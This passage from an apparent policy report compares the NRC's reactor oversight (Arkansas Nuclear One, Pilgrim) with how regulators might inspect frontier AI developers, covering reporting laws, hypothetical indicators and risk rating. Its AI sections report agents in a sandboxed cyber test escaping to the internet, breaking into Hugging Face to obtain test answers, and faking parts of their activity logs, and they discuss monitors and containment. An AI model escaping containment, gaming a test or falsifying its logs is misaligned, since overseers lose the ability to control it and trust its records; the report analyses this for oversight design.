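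The team found that workers were willing to raise safety concerns but doubted managers would deal with more routine problems. An outside assessment had found that staff "tolerated, and at times normalized, degraded conditions". Entergy had not investigated the causes of its safety culture problems, and the team saw little improvement since that assessment. Browning's claim that the plant could run safely was consistent with the NRC's conclusion, but it did not fully describe the plant's safety culture.

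The inspectors also issued 16 Green findings. One was that Entergy had not updated its main risk model for Unit 1 since 2009 or for Unit 2 since 2008, although its own procedure required an update every four years. The NRC noted that this affected the accuracy of performance indicators and the plant's daily decisions about maintenance risk. Nearly three years after the accident, Entergy's supervision of contractors was still not fully effective.

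These causes are a problem for the theory behind the cornerstones. The ROP's designers assumed that weak management would soon enough lead to a crossed threshold or a serious finding. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the effects of the staff cuts built up slowly from 2007, yet both units were still in Column 1 when the NRC completed its ratings of the accident in 2014. The large inspection explained the decline well, but it took place only after a fatal accident prompted it.

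### Commitments and clearance

When the inspection started, Entergy's recovery plan had no adequate way to measure whether its actions had worked. Entergy responded with 14 more detailed plans that included goals and measures of effectiveness. On 20 June 2016 the NRC (2016) announced a confirmatory action letter based on Entergy's commitments, which covered contractor oversight, the corrective action programme, leadership, equipment reliability and safety culture. The NRC planned to check progress about every three months.

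The NRC carried out another supplemental inspection at Unit 2 in March 2018, using the procedure for Column 2 problems. It returned both units to Column 1 in June 2018.

| Date | Step | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2013 | The stator falls | 0 |
| 24 March 2014 | Preliminary Red and Yellow for the accident | 358 |
| 23 June 2014 | Final Yellow for both units | 449 |
| 9 September 2014 | Preliminary Yellow for flood protection | 527 |
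| 22 January 2015 | Final Yellow for both units | 662 |
| 4 March 2015 | Both units enter Column 4 | 703 |
| 25 January 2016 | Main supplemental inspection begins | 1,030 |
| 20 June 2016 | NRC announces the confirmatory action letter | 1,177 |
| June 2018 | Both units return to Column 1 | About 1,900 |

The NRC took 449 days to rate the accident, compared with the 421 it later took at V.C. Summer. Most of the 449 days passed before the preliminary letter, and the dispute with Entergy took 91 days, one more than the NRC had promised. Limiting the time for argument would therefore have saved little, so a faster process would have needed quicker investigation and analysis. The federal workplace safety agency issued its citations over the accident after 179 days, though it did not have to estimate the risk of core damage.

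Once the second Yellow finding was final, the NRC took only 41 days to move the units into Column 4. The main inspection began 327 days after that move, and the units stayed in Column 4 for about 39 months. The case lasted just over five years from accident to clearance.

The formal response was slow, but the NRC did not wait for the ratings before acting. It sent a special team after the accident, and its inspectors watched many of the repairs and the lifting of the replacement stator. It was slower to investigate the wider weaknesses at the plant. Under the ROP, nearly three years passed before the main team arrived to examine the organisation that had approved the broken rig.

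### Pilgrim and the rules of 2026

Entergy's Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts also entered Column 4 in 2015, without any Yellows or Reds. According to an NRC explanation in a forum post, *Uh Marlin must not be paying attention to what Column 4 means*, the plant had two White indicators in initiating events from late 2013 and a White finding in mitigating systems from early 2015. At the time, two Whites were enough to degrade a cornerstone. Because the initiating events cornerstone had stayed degraded for so long, the third White made it a "repetitive degraded cornerstone", which put Pilgrim in Column 4.

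The NRC confirmed Entergy's commitments for Pilgrim in August 2017. They covered seven areas, including safety culture, human performance and the quality of procedures, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017). In June 2018 NRC staff told the commissioners that Pilgrim would stay in Column 4 until Entergy showed that the plant's improvement would last. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019, after thousands of hours of additional reviews and inspections, according to Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight* (2019). Entergy closed the plant about three months later.

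The table applies three versions of the entry criteria to both plants' inputs. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the NRC accepts Entergy's own colours for Unit 2.

| Inputs | Early 2015 | 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Unit 1: two Yellows | Column 4 | Column 4 | Column 4 |
| Arkansas Unit 2: two Yellows and a White | Column 4 | Column 4 | Column 4 |
| Pilgrim: three Whites | Column 4 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
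| Constructed: Arkansas Unit 2 with three Whites | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |

Arkansas Nuclear One would get the same response today. The NRC would not exclude the flood finding as an old design issue, because the accident revealed the faults and Entergy had not found them through a voluntary effort. Credit for licensee-identified findings would not change the response either, since it applies only to White findings.

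The outcome for a plant in Pilgrim's position has changed twice. The NRC (2015) was already proposing a new definition of a degraded cornerstone that May, which took effect in December, shortly after Pilgrim had entered Column 4. Under the old rules, Pilgrim had the same kind of inspection and commitments as a plant with two Yellows, whereas under the 2026 rules it would get a Column 2 inspection and a discussion with a branch chief or division director.

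The 2015 response looks too strong if each of the three Whites is judged only on its own significance. But the first two were still open more than a year after they appeared, which suggests that Pilgrim was slow to solve its problems. The number of areas in its recovery plan also suggests this, although an inspection that deep would probably find weaknesses at most plants. Column 3, the result under the 2024 rules, seems the most proportionate of the three outcomes. Under the new rules, Pilgrim would have stayed in Column 2 no matter how long the three Whites remained unresolved.

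Pilgrim also qualifies the argument that the rule on accumulated Whites had become unnecessary. Gavrilas, the NRC official who proposed dropping the rule, noted that no plant had entered Column 3 by accumulating Whites since 2015. That is consistent with Pilgrim's history, since its first two Whites would have put it in Column 3 earlier. But it leaves out Pilgrim's move to Column 4 in 2015, which resulted from the same kind of accumulation.

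In both cases, the written rules left little discretion in choosing the column once the colours were set. The colours were much harder to predict because they depended on important judgements about recovery times and flood frequencies. Entergy and the NRC disagreed by up to two colours about the same accident.

Two cases cannot show how well the system works in general. Both plants belonged to the same company, and both are known because the NRC eventually put them in Column 4, so they provide no evidence about declining plants that it missed. The NRC's contribution to their recovery is uncertain because there is no similar plant without the extra inspections to compare them with. Applying the new criteria to old inputs assumes that today's smaller inspection programme would find the same problems. Pilgrim closed so soon after returning to Column 1 that nobody could see whether its improvement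 would have lasted.

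## Gathering comparable evidence at a frontier AI developer

At Arkansas Nuclear One, NRC inspectors could test Entergy's claims about flooding by walking around the plant and checking the height of a road. A regulator that wanted to rate AI developers in the same way would also need evidence it could check for itself. As of late 2026, the European Commission can legally demand some of that evidence, while US states mostly receive developers' own reports about themselves.

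### What authorities can obtain in late 2026

Three US states have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

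The California and New York entries below come from the statutes, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026).

| Who receives the evidence | Deadline for serious incidents | Other evidence | Access to models, offices and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: the Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Documents and information on request | Models, up to the level of an employee's access |
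| California: Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | No right of inspection |
| New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | As in California | No right of inspection |
| Illinois: the state emergency management agency | 72 hours | Framework, a report with each new model, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Through the auditor |
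| US federal government | No comprehensive AI law | None under such a law | None under such a law |
| Testing institutes, by agreement | As agreed | As agreed | Whatever the developer allows |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, this report goes to the police or another suitable authority.

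Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its equipment against cyberattack, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has also issued a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

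These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

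*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the infrastructure that runs it. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the officials tried. EU evaluators may change the state of the system while they test it, which goes beyond the NRC's practice of having inspectors watch the licensee's staff operate the reactor.

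But Article 92 gives the AI Office a reason to investigate particular models, while the NRC inspects every plant however well it performs. The access rules also cover only the model and its infrastructure, not the developer's offices or employees. The AI Office has broader powers over a product, such as a chatbot, if the same company built the underlying model. SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority over such products. Under EU product law, these powers generally include on-site inspection, but it is unclear how far officials could use them to examine the testing of an unreleased model.

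Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, not counting its regional specialists. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

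The states also keep much of their evidence confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2027. New York will do the same from 2028. The NRC publishes most of its findings plant by plant, so outsiders can compare licensees and challenge a rating. Anonymous totals from only a handful of developers would not let them do either.

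A federal rule could replace some of this reporting, because California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### A breach that the reporting laws missed

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, found an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers.

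*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that none of the three state laws clearly covers such a case. All three define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and thereby demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The paper adds that a regulator often cannot tell whether these conditions are met without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

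California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A nuclear regulator with a similar threshold would hear about injuries but about few of the failed pumps and reactor shutdowns that make up most of the ROP's evidence. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In Europe, the legislator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

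The details came from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected something irregular weeks earlier, in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute also depend on developers' consent. Investigators in that position can learn a great deal about what the models did but very little about how the company was run.

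Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt. A developer could send a short notice at first and a full report after dealing with the problem, and the authorities would have powers to investigate. This would bring the reporting duty much closer to the NRC's approach, and trivial events would create little work for developers.

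### Working back from the harms to the areas of oversight

The designers of the ROP started from the harm they wanted to prevent and worked back to what had to go right. The same method can produce a list of what has to go right at an AI developer. The list below was made for this report, and no regulator uses it.

The harms can be taken from the state laws, which define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

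An attacker who wants a model's help with a weapon must defeat the safeguards on a released model, or steal the weights and remove the safeguards. A model acting on its own might cause harm by escaping from a test or misusing the access the developer gives it for everyday work. In each case, the developer has probably misjudged what the model can do or failed to stop the damage in time.

| Constructed area | Aim | What an inspector might sample |
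|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Know what a model can do before deciding how to protect it | Repeat a test and check whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability |
| Misuse safeguards | Stop users from getting dangerous help | Attack a released model with methods the developer has not seen |
| Security of weights | Prevent theft | Trace everyone who could copy the weights of one model |
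| Containment of tests | Keep dangerous tests away from real systems | Look for a route from one sandbox to the internet |
| Internal deployment | Limit and watch what models do inside the company | Compare an agent's permissions with the work it was given |
| Incident response | Notice trouble and stop it quickly | Follow one alarm from the first signal to the final decision |

Much of this list matches the ten topics that a framework must cover under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law), which include capability thresholds, security of weights, incident response and internal use. Test containment is not a separate topic, though a developer could discuss it under internal use. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to treat the two separately, because a company can supervise its everyday agents well and still build a weak sandbox.

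The ten topics also include internal governance, which no ROP cornerstone covers. Bad management took years to show up at Arkansas Nuclear One, so an AI regulator should probably follow the state laws' example and ask directly about staffing and decision-making, even if it cannot rate the answers.

Illinois requires yearly audits. Dunne (2026) describes the requirement as unique in the United States, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it comes with detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody yet has the infrastructure to carry out such audits credibly. That is a serious objection to relying on the first few audits, but auditors are unlikely to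 develop the necessary skills until developers are required to hire them.

A yearly audit would also miss much of what the NRC's resident inspectors see. A resident inspector at an AI developer could read the incident log every morning and examine a sandbox before a dangerous test begins. She could also have asked in May 2026 what the irregular activity was. But an inspector with access to the weights gives thieves another person to target. One who knows the staff well may also become too lenient, so the regulator would need to rotate its residents, as the NRC does. A sensible arrangement would let residents read logs and test plans and attend meetings, and bring in specialists under tighter security when someone has to examine the model itself.

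### Four possible indicators

The following indicators are also hypothetical. Inspectors or outside testers would produce the evidence for two of them, and the developer would report the others.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failures | Separate weaknesses that let a model reach a system outside its test environment | Series of dangerous-capability tests, in hundreds | Four quarters |
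| Safeguard failures | Attempts by outside testers that obtained prohibited help | All their attempts | One quarter |
| Unmonitored internal use | Hours that AI agents worked inside the company without a working monitor | All hours that AI agents worked inside the company | One quarter |
| Detection drills | Planted incidents that staff noticed and passed to the responsible manager within 24 hours | All planted incidents | Eight quarters |

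The definition of a containment failure has to specify what counts as one failure. In the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack, so a count of agents would be very large even if they had all used the same few flaws. Counting the flaws is closer to the NRC's practice of tracing several results to one deficiency.

The denominator, the number of test series, is easy to manipulate. A developer that finds 2 weaknesses in 50 series has a rate of 4 per 100. If it splits every series in two, the rate falls to 2 per 100 without any improvement in its sandboxes. Developers also differ in what they call a series, which makes comparison unreliable. A developer could get the best score by running only easy tests or failing to notice escapes, and penalising every escape would encourage both. The NRC faced a similar problem with emergency drills, and chose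 not to penalise mistakes that licensees catch and correct themselves.

Safeguard failures are fairly comparable across developers if the same testers use the same secret methods on every developer's models. Developers could still train their models to resist the known style of attack, so the testers would have to keep changing their methods, which would make results harder to compare from one year to the next.

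A low success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers succeed in 2 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.1%. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the two successes came from a trick that works every time, an attacker who learns it will succeed on the first attempt. Testers should therefore report any repeatable method separately, whatever the average success rate.

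The percentage of internal agent hours with no working monitor doesn't show what the unmonitored agents could do. If agents work a million hours in a quarter and 20,000 of those hours are unmonitored, the rate is 2%. Those 20,000 hours could all involve agents that can change the company's security settings, while the monitored hours go to routine programming. The rate is also hard to compare across developers, because one may run a single agent for ten hours while another runs ten agents for an hour each and gives them far more access.

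A developer could lower the rate by counting a very weak monitor as working. The monitor's records may also be wrong, since some agents in the OpenAI case faked parts of their own activity logs. The NRC never had to design an indicator for this problem, because a licensee's pump cannot alter the maintenance records. Inspectors would need to check a sample of the records against logs that the agents could not change.

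Detection drills come closest to a usable indicator because the inspector knows how many incidents there were. The inspector might plant a fake attempt to copy model weights, or arrange for a test agent to request access it should not have. Staff may learn to recognise the drills, or managers may warn them, so the inspector should choose the time and method without telling the company.

The main weakness of testing with planted incidents is the small number of tests. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted incidents, their score is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Good performance on these tests may also be weak evidence that staff would catch a new kind of attack that nobody thought to plant.

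None of these indicators measures the security of model weights. Thefts are rare, and a competent thief tries to leave no trace, so a count of zero could mean excellent security or very poor detection. The NRC had the same difficulty with design faults at nuclear plants, so it relied on inspectors to assess them instead of using an indicator.

The NRC could base many of its White thresholds on the records of about 100 reactors. Perhaps ten AI developers, whose models change several times a year, would provide too few records to set thresholds the same way. At first, a regulator should use these indicators to decide what to inspect, as NRC staff proposed in 2025 for some of the NRC's indicators, and should not count them in any rating. Detection drills could count toward a rating after a few years of results.

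### The standard behind a finding

To establish a performance deficiency, an inspector would have to prove that the developer failed to meet a standard and should have foreseen the problem. Both would be hard to prove, as the Hugging Face breach shows.

The state laws set no technical standard for sandboxes, so whether OpenAI failed to meet a standard depends largely on what it had promised. The NRC's test also covers what a company should have foreseen, which is broader than what it expected. Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape and plan such an attack, but METR had reported some months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. To judge whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, someone would have to find out how it interpreted that warning in May, and the outside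 investigators had agreed to leave the company's response out of their work.

The developer's own framework could serve as the missing standard. California and New York already require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists failing to comply as a violation. According to a summary quoted in Fortune (2026), California lets developers choose their safety plan and change it as needed, but they may not violate it or lie about it.

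Critics have twice accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged a violation over the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing document is the easiest kind of breach for outsiders to find, while promises about sandboxes or internal monitoring are much harder for them to check.

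### For and against using the developer's framework

The main argument for using the framework is that developers know the technology best and can change their practices faster than a legislature can change a law. For this reason, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) supports letting companies design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims, partly because this produces evidence for later rules. The ROP offers a precedent because it holds licensees to standards they have imposed on themselves, and a developer would have little basis for calling its own commitments unreasonable.

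For licensees, though, those standards supplement a detailed licence and federal rules. AI developers have far fewer binding requirements beyond their own frameworks. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. For example, a developer that promised two weeks of outside testing before each release but allowed only one would have a performance deficiency. A developer that promised no outside testing and did none would not, even though it did less. If findings lowered a developer's rating, its lawyers would advise it to promise as little as possible.

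Developers also benefit from making vague promises. The NRC's process for dropping minor disputes already favours licensees with unclear documents, and a developer's framework can be far vaguer than a licence. New York's law may help a little because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Developers can also weaken a commitment and publish the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later. They can redact trade secrets and security details from the published framework, so outsiders may not see the whole standard.

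Even a precise promise has limited use if nobody checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Arnold and Llerena add that a company has a reason to do fewer or weaker risk assessments if it must report only those it carries out and no rule sets a minimum. California's quarterly summaries have this flaw, because they cover "any assessment" of internal use and the law does not say how thorough an assessment must be.

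These objections are reasons not to use the framework as the only standard. A regulator could set a short common minimum for each area of oversight and judge every developer against it. For containment, the minimum might require someone outside the test team to check a sandbox before a model runs in it with its safeguards switched off. Findings under the minimum would be comparable between developers. The regulator would still enforce promises that go further, but would list findings about them separately so that a cautious developer did not look worse than one that had promised nothing.

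Someone would have to write that minimum, and the EU has the clearest route, because the AI Act provides for European standards that would replace the code of practice as the main way to show compliance. New York's office can also make rules, but the additions mentioned in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) concern reporting and publication. The minimum would also need frequent revision, which would bring back some of the problem that made frameworks attractive. It could stay short if it covered only practices that nobody could defend omitting, such as keeping activity logs where the agents cannot alter them.

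The regulator should also prevent developers from escaping a finding by changing the commitment it is based on. It could hold a developer to the framework that was in force when a test or release began, and require notice before the developer weakens any commitment. Developers could still update their methods, but inspectors would know which version of the framework to apply.

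## Rating findings about AI developers without an agreed risk measure

Once an inspector has shown that an AI developer broke its own framework or a common minimum, someone has to decide how serious the failing was. For a reactor, the NRC can usually work this out from ΔCDF, the increase that the deficiency causes in the estimated frequency of core damage. An AI regulator would lack most of what that calculation depends on: an agreed bad outcome, a model of the paths that lead to it, data on how often things fail, a stable baseline, and a common scale for very different faults.

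### What ΔCDF depends on, and what exists for AI

Engineers agree on what core damage is, and it comes before almost any serious harm to the public from a reactor, so the NRC can act on it before anyone gets hurt. The state AI laws name a final harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no earlier event that almost always comes before it. The theft of a model's weights and a model's escape from control are candidates, but a user could get a model's help with a weapon without either.

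People also disagree about what such events are. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews definitions of "loss of control" in the AI literature and in defence, aviation and nuclear power. It finds none that policymakers could readily apply, and proposes three degrees of loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that "AI incident" also has several meanings. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while another repository includes only events that become public. Under that second definition, OpenAI's sandbox breach became an incident only when the company disclosed it.

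Modelling the paths to harm is harder still. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why fault trees do not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power system into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into comparable parts. The model's behaviour also changes with further training and new releases, and it can fail in ways that no analyst included in the fault tree. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

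The defences around a model are easier to divide, and an analyst could draw an event tree for an escape with branches for the sandbox, the monitor and the staff who respond to alarms. But the branches would not be independent. A model capable enough to escape the sandbox is also more likely to get past the monitor, so the combined protection would be weaker than an analyst would calculate by multiplying the separate failure rates. Nuclear plants have the same problem when contaminated fuel stops two diesel generators at once.

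Little failure data exists for such a tree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep attacks quiet. Data more than a year old may no longer apply. AI developers see misuse that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm. But case studies cannot give a failure rate, because they leave out misuse the company did not notice.

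The NRC's baseline, the normal risk of a particular plant, changes slowly, but AI capabilities change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have exceeded the earlier projections. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it will more than triple in 255 days, the NRC's target for rating a finding.

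Twice the ΔCDF also means twice the risk, whereas most scales of AI harm only rank harms by severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses severity ratings from 0 to 5 for 1,498 incidents collected at MIT and warns that the labels alone do not justify treating the steps between levels as equal.

Scales also differ in how they compare one kind of harm with another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, has a five-level scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in property damage. Taken literally, this equates one death with $100,000 of damage. The state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion equate one death with $20 million, 200 times as much. Probably nobody intended either exchange rate, but a regulator that rated weapons, fraud and power cuts on one numerical scale would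 have to set a rate.

### Estimating AI risk in numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues still think probabilistic risk assessment is worth adapting. In their method, assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, then trace how each could lead to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the estimates into a "risk report card". The bands avoid false precision, and the written record lets another assessor see which assumption to challenge. But when there is no record of past failures, assessors still have to rely on judgement to choose a band.

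Murray and colleagues went further and put numbers on nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type they multiplied four factors:

**Expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

They first estimated each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI, then for attackers with an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two public cybersecurity benchmarks. To find the chance of success, they split the attack into steps and multiplied together the chances of completing each step, given success in the one before. Finally, they drew random values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

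Nine human experts estimated the numbers for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This scenario alone needed 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

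The AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies. Some of that decrease came from the method, because the AI estimators often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline and left out some of the rare, very large losses, which lowered the average.

In the small-business scenario, where the human and AI estimators could be compared, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. But the AI estimators' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, which is wider than one of the NRC's colour bands.

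Modest disagreements about risk factors compound when the factors are multiplied. Suppose 200 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard on an AI model then fails for 30 days. One expert thinks the failure raises each of the four factors by 10%, and another thinks it raises each by 50%.

| | All factors up 10% | All factors up 50% |
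|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss during the failure | $14.6 million | $50.6 million |
| Increase over the baseline | $4.6 million | $40.6 million |
| Increase for 30 days | $0.4 million | $3.3 million |

If the threshold for White were $1 million, one expert's estimate would make the finding Green and the other's would make it White. Nuclear risk estimates can also differ widely. The NRC's first risk estimate for the accident at Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One was about 80 times Entergy's, but the two sides could narrow that gap with facts about boiling water and temporary cables. There are few comparable facts about how many more people would attempt a cyberattack if a safeguard failed.

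Even perfect versions of these risk models would not be enough for a rating, because they compare a world with AI to a world without it. A regulator needs to know how much risk is added when a developer's safeguard fails, and that depends partly on other companies. In 2025 AISI found that AI models with freely downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it later found a narrower gap. If attackers can get the same help from a free model, one developer's failure adds little risk. The developer's colour would then improve whenever a competitor released a dangerous free model, even though the developer's own work had not changed, which would make the colour a poor measure of that work.

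Exposure time is also a problem because the risk from an AI developer's lapse can outlast the lapse itself. When a licensee repairs a pump, the additional risk ends. But if someone has copied a model's weights, fixing the security flaw does not recover them, and a user who learned something dangerous in those 30 days still knows it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "high risk" does not allow. This is a good reason for a regulator to sponsor such models. For now, the models are better suited to choosing what to inspect than to setting a developer's colour rating, because an estimate may vary by a factor of ten depending on which experts the regulator asks.

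### Limits on risk, and who might set them

A risk threshold is the highest level of risk someone will accept, such as the NRC's goal of less than one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that AI companies did not seem to use such thresholds and instead defined unacceptable models by what the models can do.

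"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways a company could use a risk threshold, which states how much harm is acceptable and at what probability. The company could estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with the threshold, or it could use the threshold to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The paper recommends the second use for now, with capability thresholds guiding most decisions, because risk estimates are too unreliable. Setting a risk threshold still makes the choice of how much risk to accept explicit, whereas a threshold defined only by capability leaves it unstated.

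The later work by Murray and colleagues is partly an attempt to supply the missing estimates. They think regulators would agree more easily on expected-harm thresholds than on capability thresholds. This may be true, but an agreed threshold is of little use if two competent estimates of the same model's expected harm fall on either side of it. A developer that made its own estimate would also have a strong incentive to prefer the lower one.

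Governments have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. The state laws specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe but not what probability of one is acceptable. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the EU's code of practice singles out four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. The code leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

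The most recent international statement does not change this. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, and the French presidency published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories include the United Kingdom, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the full text, contains no probability, amount of harm or level of capability at which a developer must stop. It refers to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the limits could still differ from country to country.

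The Paris Call's signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also saw value in aligning how they classify incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth. The criticism is fair because the text sets no deadlines or penalties. Still, a shared classification of incidents would help a rating system more than another general promise to keep risk low, because it would let regulators compare cases.

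### Why capability is not risk

Developers' frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, the developer must apply stronger protection. OpenAI, for example, puts a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model, then unreleased, had reached this level.

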